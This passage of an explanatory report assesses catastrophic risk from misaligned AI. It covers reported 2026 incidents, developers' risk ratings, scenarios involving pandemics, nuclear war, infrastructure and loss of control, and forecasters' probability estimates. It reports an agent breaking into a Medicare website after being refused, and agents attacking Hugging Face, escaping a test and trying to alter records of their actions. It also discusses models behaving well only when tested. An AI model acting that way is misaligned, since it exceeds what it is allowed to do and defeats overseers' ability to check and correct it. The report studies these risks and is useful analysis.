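A smaller incident the month before is in one way more revealing, because the agent's task, researching medical spending for OpenAI, had nothing to do with hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the AIHW, the institute that publishes Australia's disease burden estimates. It then broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

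The damage seems to have been slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and that the information the agent obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was more concerned that the agent had found a way around the website's refusal of its requests.

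The hospital agent in the earlier example behaves similarly. A researcher who asks for spending figures wants them from sources he is allowed to use, but he may not think to say so. If training rewards an agent for complete answers and seldom penalises it for how it gets them, the agent may treat an access restriction as part of the problem to solve. This is only one possible explanation, since OpenAI has not shown which part of the training caused the behaviour. This agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident doesn't show how those models would respond to the same request.

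OpenAI took almost two months to document the break-in, after a review of billions of training and test runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the incident. The agency's security staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

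On 10 November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of an official review. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review asked officials to consider requiring AI companies to report when their models misbehaved, but did not create a requirement or set a date for it to begin. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* instead reported that companies would have to tell the government immediately.

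### How developers interpret the incidents

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had hacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress the cause was a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

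A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached a real target, but it explains why the model attacked only if the model thought the target was part of the exercise. A model that made this mistake might behave well once someone fixed the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face can't be excused this way, because they wrote that they were going beyond their task. Fixing the test would have protected Hugging Face without making the agents any less willing to cheat.

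On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the disclosed incidents had made it less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

The "low" rating is a judgement and is not based on a count of past disasters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports it with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The rating therefore depends heavily on the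 company's ability to detect a badly misaligned model before relying on it.

Anthropic acknowledges that this ability may be weaker than it believes. Its models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. The models' abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as the company builds larger ones, making experience with earlier models a poor guide.

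METR's review of the risk assessment was much less extensive than its investigation at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

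### From present systems to stronger ones

All the 2026 incidents are compatible with a rating of "low", because they caused no known deaths and fell far short of a catastrophe. People could still stop the agents, and Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off their access. The agents' goals were also narrow: one was trying to get spending figures and the others were trying to pass a test. There is no evidence in either case of a plan to keep power after the task was over.

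More capable systems could be more dangerous even if they were no more willing to break rules, because they could do more by breaking them. An agent that will break into a company's network for a test score might do much more damage if it could also get into a hospital network or a power grid. But developers now have detailed records of the behaviour and can train against it. That training might remove the behaviour, or it might teach systems to avoid only the versions that overseers catch.

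Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written down their plans in ordinary language. Many of the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. A system that disguised its reasoning would leave investigators with far less evidence of what it was trying to do.

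## How could a misaligned AI cause deaths on a catastrophic scale?

A misaligned AI might kill people on a catastrophic scale by causing a pandemic or a nuclear war, by cutting off power, water and food, or by gradually taking over decisions in the institutions that keep people alive. Causing extinction would be much harder. No misaligned AI has done any of these things, so the evidence comes from experiments on individual steps, past disasters, and attempts to work out what an AI would need to succeed.

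Much of that evidence concerns misuse, such as a terrorist making a virus with a chatbot's help. In the misaligned version of this disaster, the AI has the harmful objective, and people either help unknowingly or play no part. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks misuse is the greater risk "in the next year or two", according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He also stresses that his fears about extinction concern future systems, not current ones.

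### What extinction would require

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its three researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

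They examined three methods, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not tell whether engineered pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule them out. They judged that overheating the planet with gases much more potent than carbon dioxide was a true extinction threat, although it was unclear to them how AI would help cause it.

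Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing
4. the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

Killing many people requires less of an AI than causing human extinction. An AI that started a pandemic and killed a tenth of humanity would not need to be able to survive without human engineers, because most of them would still be alive. It also would not need to have the goal of killing everyone.

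Some people dispute the first requirement even for extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN, in an article carried by Scripps News, that an AI wouldn't have to be hostile. If more computers would serve its goal and it didn't care about people, it might change the world until nobody could live there. But RAND's researchers concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Both could be right, because they are considering different scenarios. No system would make and spread a pathogen as a by-product of something else, but one that covered the world's farmland with power stations and data centres could starve people without aiming to, a possibility RAND did not study.

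### An engineered pandemic

To cause a pandemic, an AI would need to design a pathogen, get someone or something to make it, and arrange its release. The disease would then have to spread faster than health services could contain it.

AI has made the most progress on design. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI helped write complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became viruses that killed bacteria. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that these viruses don't infect humans. Making the pathogen appears harder. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares it to building with Lego without instructions, because the order, temperature and environment all have to be right. He argues in the Scripps News article that if this were simple, drug design would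 be easy too.

#### The trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with such work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. The participants attempted five tasks without being taught how to do them. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

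The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the uncertainty is very wide. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking 6.6% as the rate without chatbots, that gives:

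- Lower end: 6.6% × 0.24 = 1.6%
- Upper end: 6.6% × 2.62 = 17.3%

The trial's results are therefore consistent both with chatbots lowering a novice's chances of success and with chatbots more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

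Other results suggest that the chatbots helped a little. In the human cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days earlier. For almost every intermediate step the researchers tracked, more of the chatbot group than the internet group reached it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

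Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because videos show people how to do things with their hands. But bad advice was an obstacle as well as poor manual skills. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This matters for predictions because developers can correct a model's advice much more easily than they can improve a beginner's manual skills.

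The trial ended in August 2025, and its models are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do with the models of late 2026. It may also make the work look easier than it would be outside a trial, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process.

#### Help for experts

The trial also leaves open how much AI could help people who already have the relevant skills. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, it would have to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

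In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It was less sure about people with undergraduate-level knowledge. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether they could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons, so the CB-1 rating may be partly a precaution. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same classification, again with some uncertainty.

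The CB-2 verdict depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic replaced wording about help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with a test of whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing any of its members might meet the threshold under the old wording and not under the new one. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because the September judgement rests mostly on manual tests, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes.

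Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The virologist Marc Eloit, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, thought scientists could have done all of this work without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people. All five are possible cases of misuse by people, so they aren't evidence that an AI would start such a project itself.

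#### Could an AI do it without a willing human?

A misaligned AI would need people or machines to carry out physical tasks for it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says in the Scripps News article that a much smarter system could trick a person into building and releasing a virus, since many scientists already ask chatbots which experiments to run. Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory instead.

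The trial gives some reason to doubt that tricking a beginner would work, because beginners who wanted to succeed mostly failed even with good equipment. A trained virologist could do more, but would also be more likely to recognise what she was making. As long as AI needs people to do the laboratory work, deceiving a competent scientist for long enough is probably the step most likely to fail. Fully automated laboratories would remove that obstacle.

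Xing's second objection would also apply to automated laboratories. He points out that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but that the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply of materials. The United States has since tightened one such control with new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The comparison with chemical weapons is somewhat reassuring about pandemics, but less so than it seems. A chemical weapon kills people near where it is used, so controls that fail once in twenty years still prevent most of the deaths, whereas a contagious disease spreads by itself, so a single failure could be enough to cause a pandemic.

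#### Would a pandemic kill everyone?

The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*. The same share of today's 8.3 billion people is 83 million to 415 million. An engineered disease could therefore cause a catastrophe even if it were no deadlier than the 1918 influenza.

Extinction would be vastly more demanding. RAND's researchers think that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of people, the number left would be:

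8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000

To leave only 5,000 survivors, an AI using pathogens would have to kill about 99.99994% of everyone alive, including people who had never met an infected person. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. But some communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them in some other way.

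The American doctor Vinay Prasad argues that as a virus spreads and changes, milder and more contagious variants would displace the deadliest ones, as Omicron displaced earlier strains of the COVID-19 virus. To kill everyone with a virus, an AI would have to prevent this, which he considers biologically very hard.

This is a good reason to doubt that one outbreak could cause extinction, but viruses don't always become harmless. Selection favours milder variants when severe illness stops people from passing the virus on. If people infected others long before they fell ill, their later deaths would do little to slow a deadly variant's spread. *Extinction of the human species* describes a scenario in which most of humanity catches a disease before anyone has symptoms. Omicron is also an imperfect example, because many people had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections by the time it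 appeared, and millions had already died. Prasad writes that he doesn't lose sleep over AI, but adds that he "could be wrong, and AI could kill us all".

### Nuclear war

RAND researchers considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, or an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions or take control of the weapons without permission. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that the researchers thought none of this possible "at present" because command systems have strict safeguards.

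An AI that tried to take direct control of a nuclear facility would probably fail to get in. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out in the Scripps News article that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. But Stuxnet also shows that a person can carry an attack into a facility that is offline.

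Deception looks easier, because it requires no access to the weapons. Prothom Alo quotes Russell's suggestion that an AI could persuade people to start a nuclear war, partly by hacking into early-warning systems. Leaders would still have to believe the warning and decide to fire, perhaps within minutes, and the attempt would most likely fail at this step. If governments let AI advise on that decision or make it, they would weaken the best protection they have. An ordinary error by such a system could then start a war even if the AI were not misaligned.

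A misaligned AI would usually have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war. As long as people maintained its data centres and supplied its electricity, the war would probably destroy it too. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that it would try to keep those people alive, at least until it had machines to replace them. This reason would not apply to a system whose goal was so short-term that it didn't need to survive.

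*Extinction of the human species* cites estimates that a nuclear war could kill over 2 billion people if fought between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion if fought between Russia and the United States. Most would starve, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Another team of scientists predicts less smoke and milder effects. Either way, some people would probably survive. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not irradiate all of its farmland or produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. But the survivors would be less able to cope with a later disaster, such as a pandemic.

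### Failure of power, water and food

To cause mass death through infrastructure, an AI would have to get into its control systems, stop them from working, and keep them stopped until people ran out of what they needed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI can break into a company's computers, and Gulf News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that agents might be able to take over much of the internet within months. Some experts find that far-fetched, because the internet is made up of so many separate systems.

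Research on solar storms gives an idea of what would follow, since a severe one could also cut off power to tens of millions of people. Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, explain that a long blackout would interrupt the supply of pumped drinking water and spoil refrigerated food and medicines. Hospitals would then have more patients and fewer supplies to treat them with.

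The death toll would depend on how long the blackout lasted. In 1989, a solar storm cut off power to about six million people in Quebec for nine hours. Noy and Uher cite an estimate that a repeat of a much stronger storm in 1859 could leave 130 million Americans without power for months or even years, because it would destroy large transformers that take a long time to replace. Other researchers think the grid would shut down before it suffered much damage, and power would soon return. Noy and Uher review mainly estimates of economic losses, which don't show how many people would die.

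The same uncertainty applies to an attack by AI. Engineers could often restart equipment that was switched off but not broken, so keeping the power off is the step most likely to fail. An AI could be worse than a storm in one respect, because it could attack again during the repairs. But it would have to break into many different grids, and it would lose its own electricity if it succeeded everywhere.

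A blackout of several months across a continent could be a catastrophe, especially in cities that depend on pumped water. But it would be very unlikely to cause extinction, since many people could still grow food and get water without a grid.

### A slow loss of human influence

People could also lose control without an attack, by relying on AI for more and more decisions, which Bengio and colleagues describe as passive loss of control. Suppose a government lets an AI system manage the national grain reserve and rewards it for keeping costs down. Storing grain is expensive, so the system stores a little less each year. Nobody objects, because the harvests are good and the government is saving money. After fifteen years, the officials who knew how to organise rationing have retired. Then two harvests fail in a row, and there isn't enough food. The system had the wrong objective, even though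 it never deceived anyone or resisted correction.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI doesn't need to be as capable as humans to increase existential risk. It can be a "risk factor", which makes some other disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. They consider how AI shifts power between states, companies and citizens. In 2021, for example, Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before they reached an agreement with the government. This shows how hard it is for a government to regulate a service that its citizens rely on. But the companies' managers made those decisions, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about losing control to AI.

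This route would end in mass death only if people could not reverse the decisions, and that is the weakest step in the argument. A government that saw its grain reserve shrinking could stop using the system and buy grain. The hospital algorithm and Facebook's vaccine posts show that harmful systems can stay in use for a long time, but mostly because people chose to keep them. The danger would be greater if AI ran so many connected services that switching it off would itself kill people.

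The result could be a famine or the slow decay of a health service. If people permanently lost the power to decide their own future, that could count as an existential catastrophe even with few deaths. Extinction would require a further step, such as the AI later having a reason to get rid of people or no longer providing what they needed.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) criticizes RAND's study, arguing that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI might similarly take control first, after relatively few deaths, and could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

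This criticism is reasonable, since RAND considered how an AI could kill everyone while people still had governments and armies to resist with. But the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of the population to survive, and people who expected extermination would have much less reason to surrender. Taking control first would also make only two of RAND's four requirements easier to meet. The AI would still need to have the objective of causing extinction, or at least be indifferent to it, and to manage without people afterwards.

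### Would a superintelligence find another way?

Russell's reply to anyone who finds all these routes implausible is that chimpanzees probably couldn't give all the right answers if asked how humans could wipe them out, as he told AFP in the article carried by Prothom Alo. People would be in the same position with a superintelligence. Soares likewise worries less about an AI taking over existing nuclear weapons than about one starting with almost nothing and developing something more advanced.

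Critics think this makes the claim impossible to test. In the Scripps News article, Khlaaf says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation could prove them wrong. Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" that may be fine in a debate but is no basis for legislation.

Russell's reply weakens the common argument that if experts can't think of a workable method, there probably isn't one. RAND examined three methods, and a more capable agent would not be limited to those. But the reply gives no reason to think that a workable method exists, because people would also be unable to name one if none existed. If people who believe one exists answer every failed method by saying that the AI would find another, no study of methods could count against their claim.

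A beginner at chess can't predict which moves a grandmaster will use to beat her, but she can be confident that she will lose. So it can be reasonable to expect defeat without knowing how it will happen. But her confidence comes from a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and there is no such record for AI and humanity. Skill also has limits. Even the best player can't force checkmate with only a king and a bishop, and a superintelligence would still need materials, energy and some means of acting on the world.

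Those needs are easier to investigate than the methods of an imaginary superintelligence. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, concludes that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Researchers can track whether that remains true by studying how far machines can run power stations, mines and chip factories without human workers. They can also record how often AI systems do things their overseers had not thought possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already escaped from a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate, which gives Russell's reply some small-scale support. His reply would become more convincing if much more capable systems kept surprising their overseers in this way, and less convincing if overseers could reliably predict what those systems would do.

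## How large is the risk when measured like other health threats?

The best-known estimate ranks AI among the largest threats to health this century, though much smaller than obesity. In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health estimated that preventing the malicious use of AI could avert 10.4 billion DALYs by 2100. Any such estimate depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and people who have studied the question put that probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 95%.

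### The Lancet Commission

The Lancet, a medical journal, announced the Commission in December 2022. The Commission's chairs are Christopher Murray, who directs IHME, and Natalia Kanem, who led the United Nations' population agency at the time. IHME (2022) said the Commission would examine pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity, antibiotic resistance and any other prominent threats that emerged, but did not name AI. When the 35 commissioners presented their findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026, they considered AI and nuclear war the only threats on their list that could cause human extinction by 2100.

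The Commission looked for the largest causes of future ill health that policy could reduce, so its list mixes diseases with habits and social conditions. The World Health Summit's session abstract, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, gives the measure as "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs from 2025 to 2100. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 DALYs counts as 5. The amenable part is what policy could prevent, which the Commission takes to be the difference between plausible worst and best scenarios. For climate change, the worst scenario is 4.4°C of warming and the best is about 1.8°C, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. The difference between them is 1.89 billion DALYs, which excludes harm that would occur even at 1.8°C.

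A danger had to account for more than one billion DALYs to count as a "major catastrophic threat". The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports 23.1 billion for obesity, 16.1 billion for poor education, 13.8 billion for income inequality and 10.4 billion for AI. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* gives the same figure for AI but says it is about equal to the figure for obesity. If the 23.1 billion is right, AI's total is less than half of obesity's. The Lancet's editorial says the Commission did not aim to rank the threats, and the uncertainty about AI would make its exact rank meaningless.

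#### What the AI estimate includes

The Commission calls the threat "malicious use of AI", but its analysis covers misalignment as well as misuse. It considers three main scenarios: AI helps people design and mass-produce biological weapons, autonomous weapons fail catastrophically, or people permanently lose control of a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission describing the third as "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The Commission warns that such a system might develop sub-goals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people, which is the argument from instrumental convergence.

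The estimate of 10.4 billion DALYs therefore includes harms other than those from misaligned AI. If loss of control made up a third of the total, misaligned AI would account for about 3.5 billion DALYs, still above the Commission's threshold of one billion for a major catastrophic threat. If its share were less than about a tenth, it would fall below that threshold.

Some disasters could also belong to two threats. The Commission lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI, and AI among the possible causes of nuclear war, so anyone who added up the totals might count the same deaths twice. Comparing AI with nuclear war is also hard because the figure Rzeczpospolita gives for nuclear war, about 133 million immediate deaths, leaves out famine, which would probably kill far more people.

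The Commission does not predict either disaster, as Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* points out, and the Lancet's editorial calls both unlikely. The commissioners acknowledge that the forecasters they worked with disagreed widely about AI. They also write that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has occurred, so the estimate is theoretical.

Their broad recommendations are for governments to prepare for global emergencies, support safe innovation, monitor threats continuously and work together on dangers that no country can deal with alone. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an American think tank's summary of an interview, adds that the Commission wants a yearly review of the threats and more investment in health systems that can cope with them.

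### What probability would produce 10.4 billion DALYs?

Some simple arithmetic shows how an extinction can end up with a smaller total than obesity. The following example is an illustration and not the Commission's own calculation. Suppose AI kills 10 billion people, which is everyone alive at the time, and each of them would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years:

10 billion × 40 = 400 billion DALYs

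If extinction were the only AI disaster in the estimate, an expected loss of 10.4 billion DALYs would imply a probability of:

10.4 billion ÷ 400 billion = 2.6%

Because the Commission subtracts its best scenario from its worst, the 2.6 percentage points would be the amount by which good policy could reduce the chance that AI will kill everyone, not the chance itself. Policy might lower that chance from 3.6% to 1%, or from 12.6% to 10%, and the result would be 10.4 billion DALYs in both cases. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous but that governments can do little about it could therefore agree with the Commission's figure.

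The implied probability also changes with the kind of disaster and the way its victims are counted:

| Disaster | DALYs lost | Probability implied by 10.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills 10 billion people, who lose 40 years each | 400 billion | 2.6% |
| AI kills 1 billion people, who lose 40 years each | 40 billion | 26% |
| AI kills 10 billion people in 2090, and only the years before 2100 count | 100 billion | 10.4% |
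| AI kills 10 billion people in 2050, and 5 billion people who would have been born by 2100 also count, at 80 years each | 800 billion | 1.3% |

#### The date of the disaster

Statisticians normally assign all the years of life a person loses to the year of death. A disaster in 2090 therefore causes about as many lost years as one in 2050, apart from changes in the number and age of people alive. But if a study stops counting at 2100, a person who dies in 2090 is counted as losing at most ten years. Extinction would then appear less harmful the later it came, even if it killed just as many people.

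The date also matters for policy. Slow measures such as a new treaty may take effect too late if the danger comes in the next ten years. If it comes in 2090, governments have decades to prepare, but any probability estimated today will be less reliable.

#### People who would never be born

When researchers forecast the burden of a disease to 2100, they include people who have not been born yet. A girl born in 2060 who develops diabetes at 30 because of obesity adds to the total for obesity. If AI kills everyone in 2050, she is never born and adds nothing to the total for AI. The usual rules therefore make extinction look smaller relative to ordinary diseases.

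Counting everyone who would have been born by 2100 would correct this and, in the example, double the loss from 400 billion to 800 billion DALYs. At a probability of 2.6%, the expected loss would be 20.8 billion DALYs, almost as much as the Commission's figure for obesity.

The total is much larger if later generations count too. Suppose that without an AI disaster humanity would survive for another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year and 80 healthy years per person. Extinction would then cause a further 80,000 billion DALYs. A 2.6% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of about 2,100 billion DALYs, roughly 90 times the figure for obesity. Even a 0.03% chance would match obesity.

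Longtermists think future people should be included in the count. *Extinction of the human species* cites critics who object that focusing on hypothetical future people draws attention away from disasters that people are living through now, especially in marginalised and indigenous communities. Some also fear that governments could use such high stakes to justify authoritarian rule or pre-emptive war. Counting future people also creates a practical difficulty, because almost any story about extinction will outrank malaria unless someone can show that its probability is practically zero.

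A health ministry can avoid this dispute, because the case for reducing the risk doesn't depend on counting future generations. If the probability is near 2.6%, the expected loss to people alive at the time exceeds the Commission's figure for climate change.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

All estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction come from asking people what they think. Many of those people are well informed, but they answer different questions, so a headline that compares their numbers can mislead.

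The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run several forecasting exercises. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist explains that the institute asked separately about extinction and about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction would kill over 7 billion more people than a catastrophe that kills 10%.

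Korzekwa and colleagues asked a vaguer question in the AI Impacts survey, the source of Armitage's AGI forecast. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Respondents estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or an equally bad outcome. A typical answer was 5%, and between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The 5% can't just be multiplied by 400 billion DALYs, because "equally bad" outcomes might include everyone surviving but permanently losing control.

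Individual researchers have given higher figures. Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from unaligned AI at 10% over the coming century. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts it at more than 10% within ten years. Rzeczpospolita attributes his figure to Anthropic, but Prothom Alo reports that he posted it himself. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, has said 50%, and Nate Soares has said 95%.

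| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters | existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, if AI progresses slowly | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or an equally bad outcome | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progresses rapidly | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
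| Toby Ord | extinction by unaligned AI within a century | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | extinction by AI within ten years | over 10% |
| Worried experts | existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Geoffrey Irving | extinction by superintelligence | 50% |
| Nate Soares | catastrophe caused by AI | 95% |

#### Two groups who disagreed

The 0.12% and the 20% both come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

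Their disagreement would put AI in completely different places on the Commission's list. If an existential catastrophe meant that everybody died, and policy could prevent all of the risk, the expected losses would be:

- Sceptics: 0.12% × 400 billion = 0.48 billion DALYs
- Worried experts: 20% × 400 billion = 80 billion DALYs

The sceptics' figure is too low for AI to count as a major catastrophic threat, but the experts' figure is more than three times the figure for obesity. Both figures are simplifications, because smaller AI disasters would add to the totals and policy could not remove all of the danger.

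It isn't obvious whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters, since neither group has a record of predicting extinctions. The experts know more about how AI systems work, but people who choose to work on a danger probably thought it was serious before they started. Superforecasters have predicted elections and prices well a year or two ahead, but that is little evidence that they can predict the effects of a technology over 75 years.

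Some sceptics suspect that frightening predictions from AI company employees help the companies attract investors by making their products sound powerful. That motive may make a company's public warnings less credible, but it doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic over the danger. It also can't explain the answers of academic researchers who own no shares in these companies.

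#### How the speed of progress changes the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked panel members how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. Members answered once for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and once for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

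In the slow world, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid world, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The probability by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one, so some of the apparent disagreement about danger may be disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

These forecasts can be turned into a minimum number of DALYs lost. If the catastrophe killed one billion of 10 billion people, and each lost 40 years, the loss would be 40 billion DALYs. The expected loss would be at least 0.8 billion DALYs in the slow world and 4 billion in the rapid one. The true figures would be higher if such catastrophes often killed far more than 10% of people, but the forecasting question didn't cover that.

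The panel also estimated AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe this century. The median expert put it at about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it would play some part in almost every route to disaster. Others thought that dangers such as nuclear war would remain serious without it. The Commission's problem of overlapping threats arises here too, because one forecaster might count a war that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe, while another might count it as a nuclear catastrophe.

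The people who run these surveys can misdescribe their own questions. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its first report on the panel after readers found such an error. The question involved predicting other people's judgements rather than giving one's own.

### How the AI figure differs from the obesity figure

Researchers estimate the burden of obesity from data on actual people. They know roughly how many adults are obese, how much more often those adults die of heart disease or diabetes, and how many deaths from these causes countries record each year. From this they calculate how many of the deaths would not have happened if everybody had been a healthy weight.

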